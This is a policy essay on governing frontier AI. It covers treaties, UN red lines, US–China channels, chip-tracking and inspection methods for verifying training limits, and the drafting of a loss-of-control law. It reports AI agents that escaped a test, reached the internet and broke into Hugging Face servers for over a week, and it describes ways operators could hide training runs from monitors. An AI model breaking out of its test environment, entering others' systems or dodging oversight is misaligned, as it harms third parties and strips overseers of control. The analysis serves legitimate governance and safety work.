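The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. Countries that join the treaty must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. The United States and Britain signed it the day it opened for signature. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

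The treaty would do little about loss of control. It sets no computation threshold and provides for no inspectors. It excludes national defence, and it exempts research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Because of that condition, the treaty could arguably cover an unreleased model that breaks into other people's servers, but the drafters had other dangers in mind.

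At the UN in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called for AI red lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Possible red lines include bans on AI controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without permission. Red lines are easier to negotiate than a general regulator because rivals can agree to prevent a few disasters while disagreeing about everything else. They still need careful definitions, because OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet without copying their own weights, and a narrow ban on self-copying would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have not reached an agreement.

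On 23 September 2026, heads of AI companies took their requests for international action to the UN Security Council, and the United States refused. A year earlier, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The refusal matters more in the Council than elsewhere because the United States can veto any binding resolution there.

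The G20, a forum of large economies, offers little more in the short run. The United States holds its presidency in 2026, and an international agency with its own powers would be hard to reconcile with the group's principles, which oppose creating new AI regulators. Britain plans to take up AI during its 2027 presidency and will have the advantage of both the United States and China taking part, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not law.

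The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

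The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers, and nobody at OpenAI would have understood what was happening. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel also depends on companies reporting incidents to it promptly.

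### Slow treaties and countries that stay out

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if everyone votes. The Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999, and that treaty, open for signature since 1996, is still not in force. Others move faster. The NPT took effect 20 months after it opened. If the largest AI training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, though, in 20 months it would grow by a factor of

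4.6^(20/12) ≈ 13

A limit written into the treaty when diplomats signed it could be badly out of date before it bound anyone.

Members of the ozone treaty can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both richer and poorer countries. The new limits bind even the countries that voted against them, without further ratification. An AI treaty could put its threshold in an annex with a similar rule. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the threshold, which would be even quicker but would give appointed officials a great deal of power over a major industry.

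The UN Security Council can bind countries faster than a treaty can. In 2004 it ordered every UN member, with immediate effect, to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require all countries to control advanced AI within their borders. It would need the consent of all five permanent members, including the United States, and governments might ignore an order they had no part in writing. Still, if the United States and China reached a deal, a resolution could make it binding worldwide within weeks.

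Countries that refuse to join matter less at first than their number suggests, because very few could host a frontier training run. Belfield expects the largest runs to involve only five to ten companies. A developer could still move to a country outside the agreement, much as companies move profits to tax havens. Withholding advanced chips from such countries would deter this while the chips remain scarce. Belfield admits that the same restrictions encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and algorithms that need fewer chips. As these efforts succeeded, more countries would be able to train a dangerous model, so an agreement would need more members every year to remain as effective.

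### Who controls the agency and who benefits

A body strong enough to stop any developer could also decide who gets an extremely valuable technology. Maas and Villalobos report Howard's warning that central control would favour the leading laboratories and anyone willing to steal from them. Belfield replies that power is already concentrated, since only four or five large companies and their partners could afford frontier models in 2024. Going from four projects to one would still be a serious change, because a government or customer that objects to one of four developers can turn to another.

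Separating inspection from development would help, because an agency that inspects but doesn't build has less to gain from cheating. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose has this advantage over the consortium. An agency's voting rule would also matter. With one vote per country, developing countries could outvote the United States and China together on every question, while votes based on computing power would let the United States outvote nearly everybody. When the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of its members and of members who supply 60% of the money. An AI agency could combine members and computing power in the same way, so that the leading powers could block a decision but couldn't force one through alone.

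Poorer states are already being excluded. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. A catastrophe would harm these countries too. Under Belfield's plan, they could import large numbers of advanced chips only after building a regulator that satisfied the agency, whose founders would all be rich states.

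Promises to share benefits are weak compensation if the limits apply at once and the benefits come later. Poorer countries have reason to doubt such promises, since many of them complain that the NPT permanently divided countries into those that may have the bomb and those that may not. The consortium could supply medical discoveries at almost no extra cost, but its members would still decide which discoveries were safe to release. A firmer offer would start on the first day, with guaranteed access to computing power, places for researchers, or help in setting up a safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes that could serve several countries.

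### Armies and secret programmes

Most governments want to keep military AI out of civilian agreements, and the Council of Europe treaty excludes it. A similar exemption could make a limit on training ineffective, because a company could exceed the threshold by training its model under a defence contract and later sell a civilian version. Nuclear inspections have a similar but smaller gap, because a country may withdraw material from ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine.

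A treaty that covered armies, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would formally close the gap, but few governments would let foreigners inspect a military data centre. A ban without inspection has failed before. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections to that treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

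A compromise would apply the training limit to everyone, since the danger of losing control of a model does not depend on who ordered it. Separate talks, which are at an early stage, would cover the uses of smaller military models. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI in 2025, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

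### Begin with everyone, or with two

A treaty open to all countries from the start would have a stronger claim to legitimacy, because poorer countries could help set its terms. Developers would also have fewer places to move to avoid its rules. But it would be slow, and Maas and Villalobos note the common concern that very broad groups agree only on what their least willing member will accept. In 2026, the least willing member would probably be the United States.

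An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the leading developers. It would address the race directly, since each country mainly fears falling behind the other. A US president could also make a modest agreement without Senate approval. The first terms might be limited to steps such as giving notice of very large training runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement to warn each other at least a day before launching long-range missiles. Belfield suggests that an allied project could share similar facts about its training runs with rivals without revealing how the models work.

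A two-party agreement is vulnerable because either party can end it. The American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted three decades and collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew. Other countries might also see a two-party AI agreement as a duopoly, especially if the two powers limited everyone else's models more tightly than their own.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finished negotiating the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 in less than two weeks, then opened it to every country, and more than 100 signed. After years of failed talks on inspections, they left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement could begin the same way, with limits that the United States and China can already check and a clause letting other countries join on equal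 terms. It would not bring in every holdout, just as the test ban did not stop France from testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 or China until 1980.

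## Checking that an agreed limit is obeyed

Most plans for verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are obeying it, start by finding and monitoring specialised chips. They do so because a training run needs thousands of these chips and leaves no traces comparable to those that let other countries detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

Chips are well suited to checking that a limit is obeyed because governments can count them, few companies can make them, and frontier training concentrates them in large buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how narrow the supply chain is. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them. Software and data are much harder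 to control because they are easy to copy.

### How many chips, for how long

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second while training a model. Its top speed is higher, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. In a day it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations, so a run of 10^26 takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
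|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

To enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, inspectors would mainly need to watch sites with about 10,000 chips or more. Each would draw at least 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Nobody would spend eight years training a model that large on far fewer chips, because it would be obsolete long before it was finished.

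A lower limit is much harder to police. The limit in the MIRI agreement is 10^24 operations, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to produce the same ability, so inspectors have to find smaller sites. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a thousand chips could then produce it in under ten months.

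The table also shows how often inspectors would need to check a site. If they visited every six months, a site with 100,000 chips could finish six runs of 10^26 operations between visits. The IAEA plans nuclear inspections in a similar way. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to notice its loss within about a month. An equivalent rule for the largest data centres would require almost continuous monitoring.

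### Following the chips

Every method of verification has gaps, so most plans combine several. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 hardware-related methods into four levels of readiness. Governments could deploy the first group now. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new science, methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and the rest are speculative.

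| Layer | What it detects | What it misses | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and supply records | New chips that go astray | Chips sold before the registry began | Near-term; trade data usable now |
| Declarations | Large sites and runs that owners admit to | Whatever owners leave out | Usable now |
| On-site inspection | Missing or extra chips at a known site | What the chips computed | Usable now |
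| Satellites and power data | Large sites | Small or disguised sites | Usable now for rough detection |
| Records of computation | Forbidden work on known chips | Hidden chips | Requires R&D |
| Limits built into chips | Attempts to exceed a licence | Older chips without the feature | Requires R&D; some speculative |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, including research | Small, loyal teams | Not rated |

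A registry gives each chip an identity number and records every transfer from factory to scrapyard. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible, which would give sellers a reason to check their buyers.

The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If a government secretly gathered those chips, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three days. To rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 chips, a registry would have to account for more than 99.95% of the world's stock.

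Location checks could show whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer unless someone extracts the chip's secret key.

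The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal illegal diversion, such as a location signal. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Ansari's review supports Foster's position, since it rates software location checks as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

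The bill's other options include "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting an audit could move the evidence beforehand, so audits should be random or come at very short notice.

Declarations are a relatively inexpensive way to check a limit. Each country lists its data centres, chips and large training runs, and cloud companies supply the usage records they already keep for billing. A dishonest owner can leave things out or divide a job among providers. Ansari cites an analysis in which someone hides a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures without an independent technical way to check them.

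Requiring countries to declare their data centres makes cheating easier to prove, because an undeclared site is a violation even if inspectors can't show what it was computing. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles worked this way. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and their locations, then sent inspectors to compare the lists with what was there. For years, each also kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. A chip agreement could similarly station inspectors at the few factories that package advanced chips.

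### Looking at the sites

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry and look for unexpected cables. They don't need to check everything. If an owner has secretly removed 1% of a site's chips, inspectors who check 300 places at random have a

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one gap. Random sampling works better here than in tests of a model's behaviour, because inspectors have a complete list of places to sample from. Ansari rates inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and reveals little about what the chips have been computing.

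The right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this right. One likely reason is that requesting an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Routine visits to sites chosen by lottery would not imply an accusation.

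The best clue to an undeclared site in satellite images is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

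These results also depend on nobody trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators could not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

Electricity records can also reveal large sites, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant. The records are therefore more useful for choosing where to send inspectors than for proving a violation. American–Soviet arms treaties from 1972 onwards barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. An AI agreement could copy that rule almost word for word.

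### Recording what a chip computed

An inspector could check what known chips have been doing by repeating part of the work. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records the data used in between. The inspector later picks an interval, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer had faked 30% of the intervals, ten random checks would expose the fraud 97% of the time.

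Identical calculations can give slightly different results on AI chips, so the inspector has to allow a margin of error, which a cheat may be able to exploit. The method also proves only that the declared run took place, so the inspector needs another way to check that the chips did nothing else.

One way to check compliance is to compare the computation a site declares with its total capacity, estimated from measurements such as power use. Ten thousand H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year. If the comparison is accurate to within 5%, the owner could hide about 6 × 10^24 operations a year. That hardly matters under a limit of 10^26, but it is six times the MIRI limit of 10^24.

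Another option is to use network taps to record the data that moves between chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that engineers could fit some versions of these taps to existing chips, without waiting for new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording traffic on the link between a whole cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could check a developer's claims against this record, but it would not reveal undeclared chips.

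Some of this equipment is now in trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its failures and its successes. That is the right way to test it, but success on one rack would not show that the equipment works on a cluster of 100,000 chips owned by a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both network taps and on-chip records until researchers solve several difficult problems.

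### Limits inside the chip

Many phones already run only system software that the manufacturer has approved. *Keep the Future Human* suggests similar controls for AI chips. A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or perform a licensed number of operations and then stop until it received a new licence.

In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small circuits each control an essential part of the chip, and each needs a valid licence to keep working. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for defences against attack. Nobody has manufactured one of these circuits and tested it against an attacker with physical access.

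How secure the chips need to be depends on who is trying to cheat. A company avoiding paperwork would probably attack the software, and signed software is a reasonable defence. A government could take a chip apart in a laboratory, but it could hardly do this to 10,000 chips. Planting a flaw in the design or at the factory would work better, because it would affect every chip made there. Ansari argues that because any chip can be broken, hardware should be designed to show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals are.

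Deciding who controls the licences may be harder than the engineering. If the United States could switch off data centres in India or Brazil, those countries would have good reason to buy other chips. One proposal would require approval from most or all of a group of governments. Ansari rates shared control as speculative because it has no prototype and nobody has settled what happens when one government doesn't reply.

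### People who talk

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready to use because they need no new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families.

A large conspiracy is harder to keep secret. If each member of a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is

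1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

for a staff of 200, but only 18% for a staff of 20. This layer will get weaker as AI agents replace researchers.

Employees in a police state don't decide independently whether to talk, so a calculation that assumes they do can greatly overestimate the chance that a secret project will be exposed. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect. Interviews have the same weakness, because an official may be in the room and a frightened scientist can lie. Polygraphs would not solve this, since research has not shown them to be reliable for screening.

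### What a count of chips can't show

Chip counts would miss some research, because someone can develop a better algorithm with very few chips. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Chip counts would still detect some research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and developers need big clusters to find out which are worth using. For the rest, Scher lists methods such as searches under international warrants, full-time auditors inside AI companies, and AI tools that review a company's code and report only possible violations.

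**Training across small sites.** A developer evading the limit could divide 10,000 chips among 100 buildings, each with no more visible cooling than an ordinary office. Training over ordinary internet connections is slow, but developers have found ways to train with much less communication. The volunteers who trained INTELLECT-1 across several continents in 2024 combined their results only once every 38 minutes. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. Distributed training is still far from frontier scale, but it could already exceed a low enough limit.

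*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than relying on finding hidden data centres. This is a good approach because someone who splits a cluster across smaller sites to hide it must still buy all the chips.

The same chips can train a model or run it for customers. Software can tell the two apart from patterns in power use and data traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder because a model learning this way spends much of its time producing answers, just as it would for a customer. The AI Futures Project's plan to reserve 70% of computing power for customers would depend on distinguishing training from customer use. Anthropic's 14-day wait needs more specific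 proof, showing which model a company's own researchers are using.

### Secrets, surveillance and false alarms

An inspector who can check a training run may also be able to steal information from it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both countries in an agreement have examined and trust. Developers would send encrypted records of their training runs to the centre, which would report only whether each run had followed the rules.

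A strict limit on the data leaving the building would help protect the weights. If the centre could send out only one kilobyte a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take over two million years. A valuable research idea might fit in a single day's message, though, so the two countries would also need to agree on the exact form of the reports.

Compliance is harder to check at military sites. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have no reason to enter a base. They consider detailed rules on AI weapons very hard to verify, even after five years of work.

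The risk of surveillance for ordinary people and companies depends heavily on where the limit is set. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave almost everyone alone. A limit of 16 chips would extend monitoring to many universities and small companies. Ansari reports a warning that corrupt or oppressive governments could misuse chip registries. Separating the power to inspect from the power to switch chips off would reduce that danger.

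Monitoring smaller sites produces more false alarms because there are more of them to check. Suppose a screening test catches 95% of secret training sites and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If there were 20,000 and one was a secret training site, the test would flag about 200 innocent sites and probably the secret one. A government that treated every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission where their officials could discuss suspicious findings in private, and an AI agreement would need a similar body.

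### What could start now

Governments could use declarations, ordinary inspections, satellites, trade records and rewards for whistleblowers almost immediately. Software location checks and a registry of new chips need some engineering. Together, these measures would be enough to verify a freeze on large new data centres, or the closure of existing ones. Governments can fairly easily confirm that a known building is switched off, because it draws almost no power.

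Confirming that a running data centre obeys the rules is much harder than confirming that it is shut down. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Customers would then lose the models they already use, as well as any new ones. Better verification would therefore make a pause much less disruptive, which is a strong argument for funding the research before anyone agrees to a treaty.

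Estimates differ on how long that research would take. Harack and colleagues think countries could verify rules on data-centre computation after five years of serious effort. Ansari expects the most important chip features to take six to eight years or more, because companies must design them and then replace millions of older chips. Devices added to existing data centres could arrive sooner. Ansari also warns that new features could arrive too late to cover enough of the market, because by about 2032 to 2036 more countries may be able to make advanced chips and distributed training may have improved.

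The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with a limit on underground nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in 1974 capped each explosion at 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure a blast. American and Chinese engineers could run a comparable trial with network taps on each other's server racks long before their governments agreed on a limit. Researchers from both countries have begun working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how the two sides could develop verification tools that both of them trust.

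## Joining technical, legal and social expertise

Inspectors with a network tap can find out what a cluster of chips was doing. They also need to know whether that activity broke a rule, who was responsible and what penalty would change that party's behaviour, and engineers can't answer those questions alone.

### Writing a rule against loss of control

A regulator would struggle to enforce a one-line law that required developers to prevent loss of control, though hardly anyone would object to its aim.

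The law would first need to define loss of control. In September 2026 a UN panel of scientists released a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief counts control as lost when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. As worded, failing at any one of the three is enough. OpenAI eventually stopped its agents, so a law that mentioned only stopping would give the company a good defence. Under the full definition it would probably lose, because it failed to constrain them for more than a week.

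**What engineers can measure.** The word "reliably" has to be defined with a number. A developer could cut its agents' network access at random moments and check that they stop within ten minutes. If 300 consecutive drills succeed, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail, as long as real emergencies resemble the drills. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility, traceable identity and "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires). An inspector can compare an agent's permissions with its task fairly quickly, but nobody can yet measure how hard the agent will try to get around those permissions.

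Engineers also can't decide on their own whether ten minutes is fast enough. A thousand agents each sending one request a second would send 600,000 requests in that time, and how much this matters depends on what the requests could do to other people.

A lawyer would worry that a duty to "prevent" loss of control makes a developer guilty whenever control fails, however careful it was. A duty to take reasonable care is fairer, but every case would become an argument about what was reasonable. The law could combine the two, with fixed duties for things a developer fully controls, such as drills and logs, and reasonable care for everything else. It should also treat missing logs as a violation, because otherwise a developer in trouble would have a good reason to delete them.

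A law also has to specify who must obey it. In Anthropic's three incidents, Irregular ran the test environments and Anthropic supplied the models, so each company could blame the other. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar omission in the UN panel's first report, which defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them. The omission matters little in a scientific summary, and Salvaggio notes that the report elsewhere attributes harm to design and deployment decisions. But a drafter who copied the definition into a statute would still have to specify who is liable for fines.

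**How people would respond.** Suppose a company pays $1 million for each loss of control that it reports, and an unreported one has a 10% chance of coming to light. On money alone, the company will report only if the penalty for hiding an incident is above

$1 million ÷ 0.1 = $10 million

The company might also respond by looking less hard, since it can't be guilty of hiding something it never found. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a subtler problem in a study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA and its contractors had seen damage to the space shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and because those flights landed safely, they gradually accepted the damage as normal. The OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the agents' message board in June and let the test continue may have made a similar mistake.

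A social scientist would also ask who gets hurt. The draft so far helps the developer stop its agents but does nothing for the people whose servers the agents entered, who may not know it happened.

A better law might therefore require developers to shut down any agent within ten minutes, prove in unannounced drills that they can, keep complete logs, report failures within 72 hours and warn the victims. It would punish concealing a failure more heavily than the failure itself. This version is much longer, and it drops the guarantee against loss of control because no engineer could honestly certify that.

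### The bodies that advise governments

Several bodies bring experts together to advise on rules like this one. They differ most in what can happen after they find a problem.

| Body | Who takes part | Output | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all five UN regions | An annual report and shorter briefs | Discussion at the Global Dialogue |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every UN member, with companies, researchers and civil society | An annual meeting | Nothing binding |
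| *International AI Safety Report* | Researchers under Yoshua Bengio, with an international advisory panel | A report about once a year, with updates | Nothing binding |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 AI experts independent of AI providers | Advice and formal alerts | The Commission can investigate a model or give it heavier duties |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | Joint tests and testing methods | Each government decides for itself |
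| Board in California's SB 1047 | Nine members, mostly technical | Approval of changes to the law's coverage | Binding rules, if the governor had not vetoed the bill |

The UN chose the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The panel's *FAQ* explains that no nationality may have more than two seats and that members must disclose conflicts of interest. Eight members come from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, together hold four seats, or 10%. This gives countries without frontier developers an unusually large say in what counts as established fact.

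Judging by the short biographies in *Panel Members*, at least 30 of the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI seem to work mainly in computing. The others include a journalist, a philosopher, a physician and a scholar of children's rights. None of the biographies mentions legal training, though each is only a few lines long. The panel can consult outsiders and set up working groups, so it could get legal advice, but its members will tend to ask the questions that interest computer scientists.

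The panel summarises existing research on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy, so it can warn that safeguards are failing but can't recommend a licence. It does work fairly fast. Its members finished their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and their brief on the break-in came out two months after OpenAI's disclosure.

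That report went to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Delegates agreed much more readily that everyone should have access to AI. They said very little about which forum should handle threats to peace and security.

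Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 AI Safety Summit and asked Bengio, a computer scientist, to lead it. It is narrower than the UN panel's work, which also covers farming, jobs and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments are less independent than they look. At a session in February 2026, he named agents that run for long periods with credentials and internet access as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). No regulator was required to act on the warning, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

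Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate the model, designate it as a systemic risk, or do nothing. An alert could flag a dangerous model that fell below the Act's computation threshold, for example because its developer had distilled it from a larger one. The Act asks for panel members with scientific or technical expertise in AI, so lawyers and social scientists are more likely to sit on a separate advisory forum, which can't send these alerts.

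The international network of government institutes tests models jointly, and one of its 2025 exercises covered agents. It has hands-on expertise that a panel of professors may lack, but China was not a founding member, and its joint findings are not binding. SB 1047 would have given outside experts the most power, because a state agency would have needed its board's approval to change which models the law covered. The bill reserved board seats for experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons, among others, but none for a lawyer or social scientist.

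### How science reaches the law in other fields

The most common complaint about the UN bodies is that they give advice but have no power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN panel's designers had in mind, also only gives advice. It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later.

But the two panels treat governments very differently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments help to choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it. But each assessment takes six to seven years, and political disputes have made approval harder. If the largest AI training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow more than 9,000-fold in six years, so a panel that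 worked at this pace would be describing systems that were long out of date.

The AI panel publishes without government approval, which makes it faster but also easier for governments to ignore. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, and richer countries refused. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, used to negotiate for a bloc of 134 developing countries and so knows the dispute from their side. Oweke adds that the founding resolution left the panel's rules of procedure vague because governments could not agree on them.

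Radiation protection has a clearer route from science to law, in which one group estimates the risk and another decides how much of it is acceptable. A UN scientific committee estimates how much harm a given dose does. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a separate body of experts, recommends limits, such as 1 millisievert a year for the public from most artificial sources. The IAEA puts the limits into its safety standards, and national regulators make them binding.

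This works because anyone with the right instrument can measure a dose. Loss of control has no unit of measurement, but the shutdown time in the draft law could serve as a rough measure of one part of it.

The UN could more easily copy the ozone treaty's rule that members must reassess their limits at least every four years, using reports from panels on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Governments can reject the panels' advice, but they have to consider it. A similar rule could require every government at the Global Dialogue to respond in writing to the main findings of the UN's AI panel.

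Giving the panel binding powers would probably make it less scientific, because governments would fight much harder over its members and conclusions. A duty to reply avoids most of that conflict, but it would help less in countries that have nobody to write a competent reply. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

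### Planning for the day prevention fails

AI companies' safety policies mostly cover what a company will do before a disaster. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what companies, cloud providers and governments should do together once prevention has failed. Mengesha bases this argument on comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure, and presents no new data.

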